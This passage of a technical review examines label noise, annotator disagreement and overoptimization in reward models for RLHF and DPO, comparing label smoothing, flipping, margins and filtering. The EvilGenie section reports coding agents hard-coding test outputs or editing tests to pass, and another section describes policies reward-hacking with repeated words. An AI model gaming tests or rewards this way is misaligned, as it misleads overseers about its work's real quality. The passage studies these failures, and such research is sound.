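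With 1,000 samples the gain recovers to about 1.50, because roughly ten answers have the bonus and the best of them is selected. The gain does not recover if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large ones are rare but not negligible. As $n$ grows, the largest error exceeds any difference in quality, and the expected gain returns to zero. Khalaf and colleagues cite earlier work showing that heavy-tailed errors can also make reinforcement learning from human feedback fail.

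Errors that follow a pattern can also cause overoptimization. In a toy example from Khalaf and colleagues, an answer's true reward depends on its rank $x$ under the proxy, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. True reward is proportional to $x^{12}(1-x)$, so it rises until about the 92nd percentile and then falls to zero. If the maximum true reward is scaled to 1, true reward averages 0.19 for a random answer, 0.68 for best-of-12, 0.32 for best-of-80 and 0.03 for best-of-1,000.

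This proxy would still order about 98% of randomly chosen pairs correctly. Nearly all its mistakes involve the highest-scoring answers, which are rare in a random test set but become the usual output under strong optimization. Average accuracy in a category can therefore be excellent even when further optimization will make the policy's answers worse.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) found a similar pattern in simulated robots. In one task, a robot had to feed a person with a spoon. The spoon approached from in front of the face in most training examples, so the reward model learned to reward movement towards the back of the head instead of closeness to the mouth. The reward model matched 97.6% of the test labels, but the policy trained against it succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for a policy trained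 on the true reward. In an itch-scratching task, the reward model was 93% accurate, but the policy succeeded in 1% of attempts, compared with 97% with the true reward.

These failures occurred with over 52,000 preferences based on the true reward. Tien and colleagues also tried four kinds of label noise, including random flips of 10% of the labels. The policies then performed much worse, though accuracy on the test set stayed high. With two kinds of noise, random choices between similar examples and skipped comparisons between poor ones, test accuracy was at least as high as with clean labels.

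This result shows a weakness in the simple model of independent errors, which predicts that noisy labels would only slow the rise in true reward. A reward model trained on flipped labels may learn accidental features, such as a phrase that appeared in several answers wrongly labelled as winners. A policy can then produce that phrase in every answer.

### When annotators share a bias

Random noise lowers the agreement rate, a shortage of labels leaves it unchanged, and a shared bias can raise it. The best-documented shared bias is a preference for length. Dubois and colleagues found that crowd workers and simulated annotators both preferred longer answers. The starting policy's answers averaged 278 characters. Best-of-16 raised this to 570, and PPO to 637. (The paper gives the last figure in tokens, but the researchers capped answers at 300 tokens, so it is presumably also in characters.)

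The starting policy answered a question about the most common causes of stress by listing five in one sentence. After PPO, it gave a similar list with an explanation of each cause, which some readers would find more useful.

The crowd workers' preference for longer answers also affected the evaluation. They preferred the small PPO policy's answers to the older model's 55.1% of the time, compared with 52.9% for ChatGPT's. Dubois and colleagues think this happened because they had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters. When the judges share the annotators' preference for length, the win rate can keep rising even if the policy's answers are only getting longer.

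In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, adding a length correction to the training objective did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse. The policy may have shifted to optimizing other features, or the correction may have penalized useful detail.

Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it doesn't measure the gap between labels and what people actually want. Their setup measures only how far the proxy departs from the labels.

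### Do policies exploit the most contested categories?

None of these experiments measured both human agreement and exploitation in the same categories, so they don't directly show whether one predicts the other. Wen and colleagues come closest by reporting regret by category, but they didn't measure agreement.

Aouad and colleagues' data could provide a partial test. Their noisy labels depend on the difference in gold reward, so anyone with the gold scores could calculate the agreement rate for coding, mathematics and creative writing, then compare the categories' curves. However, the researchers fitted one curve to all the prompts, and their test set has only 14 mathematics prompts and 8 creative ones, too few for a reliable comparison.

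*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) provides some indirect evidence from code. It gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems and the files that tested their solutions. An agent could cheat by writing the expected outputs into its program or by editing the tests. Nine of the problems were ambiguous because the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the instructions.

On the nine ambiguous problems, OpenAI's Codex hard-coded answers to tests in four cases (44%), Anthropic's Claude Code in three (33%) and Google's Gemini CLI in two (22%). On the other 145 problems, the rates were 0.7%, 2.1% and zero, though Gemini CLI modified the tests once. Gabor and colleagues added two of the nine only after reviewing the agents' runs, which may have inflated the rates on the ambiguous problems. Even so, the difference between the two groups is too large to put down to chance.

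But people can still agree about an ambiguous problem. If it has several valid answers and the test accepts only one, programmers would probably agree that the test is wrong. For some of these problems, cheating was practically the only way to pass. The experiment shows that agents cheat more when the measure of success is faulty, but it involved no reward model and no training.

More relevant evidence comes from two open-ended tasks, clinical counselling and creative writing. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter policy for 200 steps against a reward model for each task and used a separate benchmark to estimate true quality. The reward models' scores kept rising, but the counselling benchmark fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 and the writing benchmark from 58.9 to 54.8.

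People probably disagree more about good counselling and good stories than about arithmetic, so this seems to support the idea that contested categories are vulnerable. Baldo and colleagues also cite evidence that psychiatrists agree poorly when they rate language models' answers. However, the counselling reward model matched 78.5% of its test labels. If each label came from one annotator, accuracy that high would require annotators to agree with each other at least about 66% of the time, which is ordinary for preference data.

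By the end of training, about 60% of the policy's counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Few readers would want this repetition, so it wasn't a matter of divided taste either. Annotators who compare two stories at a time can't tell that the same word appears in all the others, so even unanimous labels might have left this weakness in the reward model.

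Baldo and colleagues then tried to repair the counselling reward model by adding about 15,000 pairs in which the preferred reply avoided the tricks they had found. Its accuracy hardly changed, at 78.6%, and the new policy learned mostly different tricks. The benchmark score again rose and then fell.

They note that policies can train for much longer when a program checks the answers, as in mathematics and code. People also tend to agree on these tasks, but comparing them with other tasks changes the source of the reward as well as the task. A fair test would train reward models on human preferences for tasks with high and low agreement, using equal numbers of labels, and check the policies' answers independently.

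Looking for exploitation during training worked better than repairing the reward model. Every five steps, another language model read 32 of the policy's answers and could propose a penalty for a suspicious pattern. With these penalties, the final benchmark scores were 3.80 for counselling and 60.5 for writing, both higher than the best scores without them. The method did not require data on annotator agreement, but it could penalize patterns only after they had begun to spread.

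## Label smoothing and label correction on Anthropic's preference data

Label smoothing and label correction change how the reward model learns from doubtful labels, so they act earlier than penalties of this kind, which apply to a policy's answers once a weakness has begun to show. Wang and colleagues at Fudan University tried both methods on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Their corrections made PPO more stable, but their way of finding doubtful labels can't distinguish a mistake from a minority preference.

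### Ten reward models vote on each label

Anthropic's data has one label per pair, so nobody can look up how many people would have agreed with it. Wang and colleagues estimated this with reward models instead. They set aside 10% of about 170,000 pairs for validation and trained ten reward models on the rest, shuffling the order each time. All ten started from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. For every pair, the researchers averaged the ten reward margins:

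$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10}\big(r_m(x,y_w) - r_m(x,y_l)\big).$$

They call this average the preference strength. In one pair, with a strength of 9.16, a user asks for a singer's home address. The preferred answer refuses, and the rejected one supplies an address. In another, with a strength of 0.003, a user wants help with a running routine and both answers just ask what kind. A pair about studying for a test has a strength of −5.86, which means that on average the models score the answer the annotator rejected much higher than the one the annotator preferred.

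About 25% of the training pairs have a negative strength, which means the average of the ten models disagrees with the label on about a quarter of the data they were trained on. An accuracy of 75% is ordinary for this dataset, and some of the disagreements are presumably the models' errors, so the 25% should not be read as the share of wrong labels.

As a check, the researchers sorted the validation pairs by strength and had GPT-4 label them too. GPT-4 matched the original label on 16.4% of the 500 weakest pairs, 54.4% of those near zero and 95.6% of the 500 strongest. None of the ten reward models had trained on these pairs, so memorization can't explain the pattern. But each extreme group is only about 3% of the validation set, and GPT-4 may share some of the reward models' preferences.

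### Training on each tenth of the data

Wang and colleagues then divided the training pairs into tenths by strength and trained a new reward model on each. The two weakest tenths produced models that did worse than guessing on the validation set. The next two produced models that were right about half the time, and the other six produced useful models, though the strongest tenth did not produce the best one. When they flipped the labels in the two weakest tenths and retrained, accuracy improved. They conclude that many of these labels were wrong.

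The same results can occur even when no label is mistaken. In the birthday poem example, readers split 80–20 in favour of rhyme, so a reward model trained on everyone's labels learns a margin of 1.39 in favour of rhyme. The minority's labels therefore get a strength of −1.39 and fill the two weakest tenths of the data. A model trained only on those labels scores unrhymed poems higher and matches 20% of the validation labels. Flipping the labels before training raises the match to 80%. If GPT-4 picks the rhymed poems, it will also contradict every one of the minority's labels.

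The correction also changes the policy. With a KL coefficient of 0.5 and a policy that starts out writing rhymed and unrhymed poems equally often, the margin of 1.39 reduces unrhymed poems to about 6% of the output. After the flip, every label favours rhyme, and unrhymed poems almost disappear.

Anthropic's data may contain real cases of this. Some of its comparisons concern helpfulness and others harmlessness, and a refusal can win under one standard and lose under the other. Ten models trained on the mixture could mark a carefully chosen label as wrong because it follows the less common standard. Using ten models doesn't help much, since they share a starting model and all their training data.

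### Label smoothing

The ordinary loss treats each label as certain. For a single pair, it keeps falling as the margin $\Delta = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$ grows, so a model large enough to memorize its training data has a reason to widen the margin forever. Label smoothing assigns a small weight $\alpha$ to the opposite label:

$$-(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(\Delta) - \alpha\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big).$$

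This is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta) = 1-\alpha$, so the margin that training aims for is

$$\Delta^{*} = \log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

The loss is lowest when the two scores differ by about 2.2 points for $\alpha = 0.1$, or about 1.4 for $\alpha = 0.2$. Beyond this margin the loss rises, so training reduces the gap.

Smoothing does much less to reduce the effect of a wrong label. Training pushes a pair's two scores apart with strength $1-\sigma(\Delta)$ under the ordinary loss and $1-\alpha-\sigma(\Delta)$ under the smoothed one. For the pair about studying, which has a margin of −5.86, smoothing with $\alpha = 0.1$ reduces this strength only from 1.00 to 0.90.

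The smoothed loss equals the average loss from flipping each label with probability $\alpha$. In a large dataset, smoothing therefore shrinks margins just as random flips would, but without the extra sampling error. Smoothing helps by preventing overconfidence when labels are limited.

The experiments fit this account. On the strongest tenth of the data, where labels were most predictable, training loss fell rapidly to almost zero while validation loss rose. Smoothing slowed the fall in training loss and improved accuracy. It had almost no effect on pairs between the 30th and 40th percentiles, where labels were ambiguous and the two answers hardly differed in score.

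### Flipping and the adaptive margin

Flipping labels makes a reward model more confident. After Wang and colleagues flipped the weakest 10% of labels, the model's predicted probabilities gathered near 0 and 1 within about 5,000 training steps, compared with 10,000 when the labels were left unchanged.

Their third technique, the adaptive margin, requires the winner to lead by the pair's preference strength:

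$$-\log\sigma(\Delta - \hat\mu).$$

The printed formula places $\hat\mu$ outside the logistic function, where it would have no effect on training, so they presumably used the version with $\hat\mu$ inside. Suppose a pair has a strength of 2 and the model already scores the winner two points higher. The loss is 0.69 instead of 0.13, so training widens the gap further. If the strength and the current margin are both −2, the loss drops from 2.13 to 0.69, so a label that the ten models reject has less influence on training.

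Adding the margin to all the data improved accuracy, but adding it to just the tenth with the strongest preferences helped only slightly. Unlike margins set from human ratings, these come from reward models trained on the same labels, so they reinforce what those models already learned.

### Validation accuracy and PPO

Wang and colleagues compared an uncorrected reward model with models that used label flipping, the adaptive margin, both, or the margin with label smoothing for pairs of negative strength. On the original validation labels, the uncorrected and margin-only models were the most accurate, peaking at around 4,500 steps. On GPT-4's labels, the accuracy of these two models fluctuated, while that of the three models with corrected or smoothed labels stayed steady.

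The researchers say that the first two models had overfitted to noise. But learning random noise would not improve accuracy on validation pairs, which the models had never trained on. Their higher accuracy on those pairs suggests that the models had learned something regular in people's choices, which could be a shared bias or a real preference that GPT-4 lacks.

For PPO, the researchers removed the KL penalty to expose differences between the reward models. Late in training, policies optimized against the uncorrected and margin-only models moved away from the starting policy rapidly and erratically. With the other three, the KL divergence rose steadily. Training was more stable with these three models, but KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved, so it doesn't show whether the answers improved.

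GPT-4 also judged the final policies on 100 harmful and 100 ordinary prompts. All four methods clearly improved responses to the harmful prompts and improved responses to the ordinary prompts less. The researchers suspect that the labels for harmful prompts were noisier, though they didn't measure agreement separately. In one example, a homeless user wants to live in a Walmart. The policy trained against the uncorrected model replies only that it cannot answer. The policy trained with smoothing and margins advises against the idea and suggests local organizations that could help.

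Another method in the same paper, MetaRM, leaves the labels unchanged and trains the reward model to spread out its scores for the policy's recent answers. GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy to one from ordinary PPO on 54% of harmlessness prompts and the ordinary one on 15%, with ties on the rest. For helpfulness, the figures were 65% and 5%. Over repeated rounds of the process, the win rate against the starting policy peaked in the third, at 69% for harmlessness and 73% for helpfulness. In the fourth, it fell to 64% and 67% while the reward kept rising. With 100 prompts in each category, those drops could be chance, but they look like overoptimization.

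People judging these answers agreed with one another 93% of the time, compared with 63% in Anthropic's original data. Comparing answers from different policies was evidently much easier than comparing two replies from similar models.

### Estimates of how many labels are wrong

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated noise in five public datasets with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a trained model's predictions.

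| Dataset | Annotators | Flagged labels |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 6.1% |
| Anthropic | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

The 39% figure for Anthropic's data can't be a rate of random errors. If it were, no reward model could match more than 61% of the labels, yet one model that Lambert and colleagues tested matched 75.7% on the helpfulness part.

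Pan and colleagues probably overestimate label errors because they score each answer on its own. They count 321,600 samples for Anthropic, about twice the number of pairs. An answer that lost to an excellent one may still be good, so a label that marks it as bad looks like an error when the answer is scored alone. The low figures need equal caution, because a consistent bias across a dataset would not produce many flags.

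### A separate smoothing rate for each category

Smoothing labels more in categories where annotators disagree more can easily go wrong, because disagreement has already shrunk the margins there. The table extends the earlier example of flipped labels, in which the true margin is 2 points and the KL coefficient is 0.5. The last column gives the better answer's share of the policy's output after optimization.

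| Labels flipped in the category | Margin without smoothing | Margin with smoothing at the same rate | Better answer's share with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 98% |
| 10% | 1.42 | 1.07 | 89% |
| 20% | 0.99 | 0.56 | 76% |
| 30% | 0.63 | 0.24 | 62% |

Without smoothing, the share in the bottom row would be 78%. Smoothing at the category's own error rate applies the same shrinkage a second time, so the policy learns even less in the categories where it already learned least.

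A different loss uses the same error rate to undo the shrinkage. If a share $\varepsilon$ of labels is flipped, the model can predict the flipped labels instead of the true ones:

$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta) + \varepsilon\,(1-\sigma(\Delta))\big].$$

With the right $\varepsilon$ and enough data, this is lowest at the true margin of 2 in every row. We could use a category's agreement rate to set $\varepsilon$, but only if its annotators disagree because of random mistakes. The poem labels contain no mistakes, so the correction would wrongly treat the minority's labels as errors and make the policy favour rhyme too strongly.

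Smoothing by category makes more sense after majority voting. If votes have removed every label in favour of unrhymed poems, smoothing at 0.2 restores the margin of 1.39 that matches an 80–20 split. But because the whole category shares one rate, smoothing would also cap the margin at 1.39 for pairs in which one poem is full of spelling mistakes and everyone prefers the other.

### Flip rates for individual pairs and annotators

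*When Human Preferences Flip* applies the corrected loss to DPO, with a separate flip rate $\varepsilon$ for each pair. A small logistic model estimates $\varepsilon$ from the answers' lengths, how improbable their wording is, and their implied rewards. For a pair with a margin of −5.86 and an estimated flip rate of 0.1, the size of the gradient on the scores is 0.02, compared with 0.90 under smoothing. At a flip rate of 0.5 the pair has no influence, and above that training favours the labelled loser. The corrected loss removes the influence of wrong labels far more effectively than smoothing does, but it would remove the influence of a confident minority's labels just as effectively.

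Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate how reliable each annotator is instead. If the current model gives the labelled winner a probability $p$ and the annotator is right with probability $\eta$, the chance that the label is correct is

$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}.$$

If the model gives the response labeled the winner a 20% chance of being better, the label is 69% likely to be correct when the annotator is 90% reliable and 27% likely when the annotator is 60% reliable. Training uses this probability, $w$, as the weight on the label and $1-w$ as the weight on its opposite, then resets each annotator's reliability to the average $w$ of their labels.

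This method has an advantage over a vote among reward models because an annotator's good record can outweigh the model's disagreement with their label. But it assumes that each pair has one correct preference. On MultiPref, it gave most annotators high reliability and sharply reduced the weight of a smaller group, who may have been careless or may have had different preferences from the others.

### Losses that random flips do not change

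Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, need no estimate of the flip rate. They use symmetric losses, for which $\ell(\Delta) + \ell(-\Delta)$ equals the same constant $K$ at every margin. One example is the sigmoid loss, $1/(1+e^{\Delta})$, which is 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.88 at −2. With a share $\varepsilon$ of labels flipped, the average loss becomes

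$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-\Delta) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta) + \varepsilon K.$$

Flips rescale the loss and add a constant, so whichever reward model is best on clean labels is also best on flipped ones.

With the sigmoid loss, however, the scores no longer show how strongly people prefer an answer. When annotators split 60–40, the ordinary loss is lowest at a margin of 0.4, while the sigmoid loss keeps falling as the margin grows. A contested pair can therefore end up with as large a margin as a unanimous one. Nishimori and colleagues prove that a correct ranking is enough for the policy to improve on its starting point. This guarantee is fairly weak, since a policy can improve and still be optimized much too strongly on contested questions.

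### Real labels and artificial flips

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from experiments in which researchers flipped the labels themselves. The table gives the change in win rate, in points, compared with ordinary DPO. Nishimori and colleagues flipped labels at random, while *When Human Preferences Flip* made the flips depend on features of the answers. HH_Golden is a variant of Anthropic's data in which the preferred and rejected answers are easy to tell apart.

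| Study | Method | Dataset | Original labels | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nishimori and colleagues | Smoothing | Anthropic | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Nishimori and colleagues | Smoothing | UltraFeedback | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| Nishimori and colleagues | Sigmoid loss | Anthropic | +1.3 | +2.5 |
| Nishimori and colleagues | Sigmoid loss | UltraFeedback | +3.0 | +5.2 |
| *When Human Preferences Flip* | Smoothing | UltraFeedback | −0.4 | +2.7 |
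| *When Human Preferences Flip* | Smoothing | HH_Golden | +1.4 | +22.2 |
| *When Human Preferences Flip* | Flip rate per pair | UltraFeedback | −0.2 | +5.5 |
| *When Human Preferences Flip* | Flip rate per pair | HH_Golden | +1.7 | +51.8 |

On the original labels, no method gained more than three points, and smoothing gained nothing on Anthropic's data. The large gain in the last row came from a test that favored the method, because a logistic formula much like the one the method fits chose which labels to flip. The researchers did make the task harder by letting the method use only the answers' lengths. The gain also reflects how badly ordinary DPO did, since flipping 10% of HH_Golden's labels with this formula cut DPO's win rate from 87% to 34%.

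The clearest test on real disagreement is Cao and colleagues' experiment with MultiPref, which they ran without adding flipped labels. Estimating annotator reliability raised the win rate of a policy built on Llama 3 8B from 39.3% to 44.4%, and of one built on Mistral 7B from 26.4% to 28.8%. A language model judged the answers, so the result doesn't show whether the annotators who lost influence would have liked the new ones.

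They also compared their method with label smoothing on machine-labelled data without added flips. Across four training objectives and two starting models, smoothing raised the length-adjusted win rate in four cases and lowered it in the other four. Their method raised it in all eight, by 1.3 to 7.0 points. The largest gain depended on assuming at the start that 90% of labels were right, and fell to between 2 and 3 points when the researchers assumed 55%, 75% or 99%.

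Pan and colleagues tested their reward models only on artificially flipped labels. Their method pairs labelled answers with the reward model's predictions so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. A pair's mismatch is larger if the two texts differ in meaning or if the label and the prediction differ. The method can leave a set share of the data unpaired, which training then ignores. With 20% of labels flipped, the method cut the squared error on HelpSteer from 0.083 to 0.063. After a short run of GRPO with a reward model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, the policy's share of safe answers on HarmBench, a test with adversarial prompts, rose from 72.7% to 74.5%.

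They chose the three datasets with the fewest flagged labels so that the unflipped test labels would be trustworthy. That is sensible for measuring accuracy, but it left out Anthropic's data and SHP, where the method would matter most. They set the unmatched share equal to Cleanlab's estimate, so the method would discard 39% of the labels in Anthropic's data.

### When correction does worse than none

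Artificial flips can also be built to resemble human errors. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) did this for simulated robots. Some of its simulated teachers made mistakes on similar movements, and others on the pairs where the reward model was least certain. The paper tested RIME, a method that keeps labels close to the reward model's predictions and flips those that strongly contradict them.

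On a running task with 30% of labels wrong, RIME reached an average return of 473 when the errors were random but only 182 when they fell on the uncertain pairs. With 40% wrong, the returns were 309 and 2, respectively. This gap is expected because RIME detects errors by their conflict with the model, and a wrong label on an uncertain pair hardly conflicts with it. But on a walking task with 30% wrong, RIME did better with errors on uncertain pairs than with random ones.

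Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that make no correction. RIME came first in 6% of cases on the running task, 37% on the two-legged walking task and 44% on the four-legged one. Four equally good methods would each come first 25% of the time, so RIME did better than that on both walking tasks. The results show that correction can do worse than no correction, and usually did on the running task, but they don't show that no correction is generally better.

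In one test, a vision-language model was the teacher, comparing images of a cart balancing a pole. It chose wrongly 45.8% of the time, yet the policy reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of errors was random (higher is better). Most of the wrong choices were between nearly identical images, where a mistake does little harm.

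## Margins from human ratings and filtering by confidence

A wrong label matters less when two answers are nearly equal in quality, so it helps to know how far apart the annotator thought they were. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta had annotators choose the better of two answers and then rate it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons and trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

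These ratings predict very well which pairs a reward model will get right. Building them into the loss improves accuracy only a little. Dropping doubtful pairs can improve accuracy more, but may remove much of the data from the categories where annotators disagree most.

### Accuracy at each rating level

The first two columns of figures show the accuracy of Meta's final reward models, each tested on its own kind of pair. The last three come from an experiment with margins, which the next subsection explains.

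| Annotator's rating | Safety | Helpfulness | Helpfulness, no margin | Helpfulness, small margin | Helpfulness, large margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
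| All pairs | 64.5% | 63.2% | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

Meta's annotators also agreed more often when the answers were clearly different, so agreement and accuracy rise together across individual pairs.

Average accuracy for a whole category is harder to interpret. The safety model was more accurate than the helpfulness model at every rating level, yet its overall accuracy was only 1.3 points higher, so the safety test set must contain a larger share of close pairs. The safety model was right 94.3% of the time when one answer was safe and the other unsafe, but only 56.9% of the time when both were safe. Pairs with one safe answer made up 18% of the safety data and pairs with two made up 47%, so a different mix would have given a very different overall accuracy for safety.

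As Meta's chat models improved during the project, annotators more often had to choose between two good answers, and the share of "negligibly better" ratings rose sharply. A category's agreement rate can fall for this reason even if the task and the annotators stay the same.

### A margin for each rating

Meta built the ratings into the loss by subtracting a margin $m$ from the winner's lead:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big).$$

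This margin has the same form as the adaptive margin from ten reward models, but human ratings determine its size. The researchers tried small margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, from the strongest rating to the weakest, and large margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

Each margin raised overall accuracy by about half a point. The largest gain, 1.6 points, was on the clearest pairs, while the large margin did slightly worse than no margin on the closest pairs. Both margins also pushed the scores into a high cluster and a low cluster, and the effect was stronger with the large margin. *Llama 2* warns that PPO can be sensitive to such changes.

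The risk is greatest where people hold strong but opposite preferences. If 80% of readers find a rhymed poem significantly better and 20% find the unrhymed one significantly better, the loss without a margin is lowest when the rhymed poem scores 1.39 points higher. With a margin of 3 on every label, the loss is lowest when the gap is 4.1 points. For a policy with a KL coefficient of 0.5, the first gap multiplies the odds of a rhymed poem by 16 and the second by about 3,600.

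### Scaling the loss instead

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA proposed multiplying the loss by the strength of the preference:

$$-m\,\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $m$ is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". This has the same effect as showing the model a "much better" pair three times. If the winner of such a pair leads by one point, the loss is 0.31 in the plain version, 2.13 with the margin and 0.94 with scaling. If the winner trails by three points, the losses are 3.05, 6.00 and 9.15. Scaling therefore penalizes bad mistakes heavily without treating a modest lead in the right direction as a large error.

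Scaling also leaves the 80–20 split unchanged when all raters feel equally strongly, because the weights cancel. When some feel more strongly than others, scaling can reverse the majority preference. Suppose 60% slightly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B. The total weights are 0.6 for A and 1.2 for B, so a model trained on every individual rating would score B 0.69 points above A. A developer may want this result, but choosing it is a decision about whose preferences count.

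NVIDIA's researchers used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to compare the three losses on 6,766 training pairs. They repeated the comparison with a model they had first trained to predict helpfulness scores and also trained policies with the DPO version of each loss.

| Loss | RewardBench | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | RewardBench, pretrained on helpfulness scores | Arena Hard, DPO policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
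| Plain | 91.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 | 92.7 | 52.8 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 93.0 | 52.6 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 93.7 | 52.9 |

Scaling beat the plain loss by about a point both times. This is fairly weak evidence because, for each loss, the researchers reported the checkpoint that scored highest on RewardBench itself. The policies' Arena Hard scores were within 0.3 points of one another, with a margin of error of nearly three points, and all were slightly below the starting policy's 55.7. However, DPO has no separate reward model, so this result doesn't show how the different margins would affect PPO.

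### Learning what the ratings mean

Both methods need someone to decide that "much better" is worth three times as much as "slightly better". Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, let the data decide. They treat each rating as a range of score differences and learn the boundaries $\zeta_k$ between the ranges together with the reward model:

$$P(\text{rating} \le k) = \sigma(\zeta_k - \Delta),$$

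where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores. If "much better" starts at a boundary of 3, an answer that leads by two points has a 27% chance of earning that rating, and one that leads by four points has a 73% chance.

The tests used two NVIDIA datasets, three starting models and two benchmarks. The best version, which uses the same boundaries in both directions, had the highest overall score in 7 of the 12 comparisons. The scaled loss also beat the margin loss in 7 of the 12, so its lead in NVIDIA's own test doesn't carry over reliably.

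The method was better than the older losses at predicting how strongly people felt. On 448 held-out pairs, it predicted the rating to within one level 72.5% of the time. The best result for a reward model trained with one of the older losses, with the boundaries fitted afterwards, was 48.7%.

The method made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for plain Bradley-Terry. When the model preferred a wrong answer, that answer's average lead over the right one fell from 3.83 points to 0.50, and the largest lead fell from about 20 to under 2.5. Smaller mistakes of this kind should be safer in reinforcement learning.

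Some of that 87% drop may just reflect smaller scores overall. The method penalizes large boundaries because the boundaries and scores could otherwise grow together without limit, and this penalty also restrains the scores. Dividing every score by 7.6 would shrink the average wrong lead just as much without correcting any rankings, and a developer could cancel the effect on the policy by lowering the KL coefficient. The drop is a real improvement only to the extent that wrong leads shrank proportionally more than right ones. Rescaling can't explain the fall in the number of errors.

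Using a single set of boundaries for all categories could also introduce errors. In HelpSteer3-Preference, multilingual annotators gave milder ratings than the others. If they did so only out of habit, shared boundaries would make the reward model underestimate differences between multilingual answers. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted every rating by one level, RewardBench scores barely changed because the boundaries moved too. Shared boundaries couldn't adjust this way to a shift in just one category.

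### What different filters remove

Developers can drop doubtful pairs instead of giving them less weight. They can filter out pairs on which annotators disagree, pairs on which a reward model has low confidence, or pairs whose label differs from a stronger model's. These filters have quite different effects when the audience's preferences are divided.

In the poem example, 80% of readers prefer rhyme. If three people judge each pair and the developer keeps only the unanimous ones, 52% of the pairs remain, and rhyme wins 98.5% of those. This triples the best margin, from 1.39 to 4.16. If a stronger model that favours rhyme rejects every label for an unrhymed poem, all the remaining labels favour rhyme and the best margin has no upper limit. A confidence filter uses only the size of the score difference, not the label, so it may drop many pairs and the rest can still split 80–20.

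### Dropping pairs on which annotators disagree

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA removed the 10% of HelpSteer2-Preference pairs whose ratings were spread beyond a set limit. When they put these pairs back, the best reward model's RewardBench score fell from 93.7 to 92.7. Reasoning fell by 2.1 points and Chat Hard by 1.5, but Safety by only 0.1. The filter seems to have helped most on reasoning, where disagreement is more likely to mean that somebody made a mistake. Using all the ratings for each pair instead of the three closest lowered the overall score to 92.3.

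*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on improving engaging chatbots already in public use, varied the training and test labels separately. Three people judged each pair. The researchers trained reward models on unanimous pairs only, on every label, conflicting or not, or on one random label per pair. They tested the models on both unanimous pairs and random single labels. Training hardly changed accuracy on the single-label test set, so they consider unanimous pairs essential for measuring progress. They also conclude that a model can often learn robust preferences from conflicting labels.

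Inconsistent labels can make real progress look smaller. If annotators split 60–40 on every pair and a model's true accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, its measured accuracy rises only from 52% to 56%.

Developers can also filter people instead of pairs. *Users as Annotators* (2025) kept the 80% of users who seemed most attentive and used their choices for DPO. A stricter filter removes more careless labels but may leave too little data. The best cut-off varied with the mix of users, so one that suits mathematics may be wrong for creative writing.

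### Dropping pairs on which a model is unsure

*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) gives the clearest figures on confidence. It used a 125-million-parameter language model to label Anthropic's data, then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter policy on the labels the small model was most confident in. The table gives the policy's score from a gold reward model.

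| Data | All labels | Top 75% | Top 50% | Top 30% | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 67.4 | 67.7 | 67.9 | 72.3 | 66.2 |
| Helpfulness | 66.8 | 67.2 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 66.4 |
| Both together | 65.9 | 66.9 | 67.5 | 67.7 | 64.4 |

Removing 70% of the pairs improved the policy in every row. But the small model was filtering its own labels, so the result doesn't show that dropping uncertain human labels would help as much. The gain was 4.9 points for harmlessness data alone and 3.3 for helpfulness data alone, but only 1.8 for the two combined. This may be because a single confidence ranking favoured one kind of data, or because the two standards conflict.

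DPO offers another measure of confidence. It treats the change in an answer's probability as a reward, so the gap between winner and loser is

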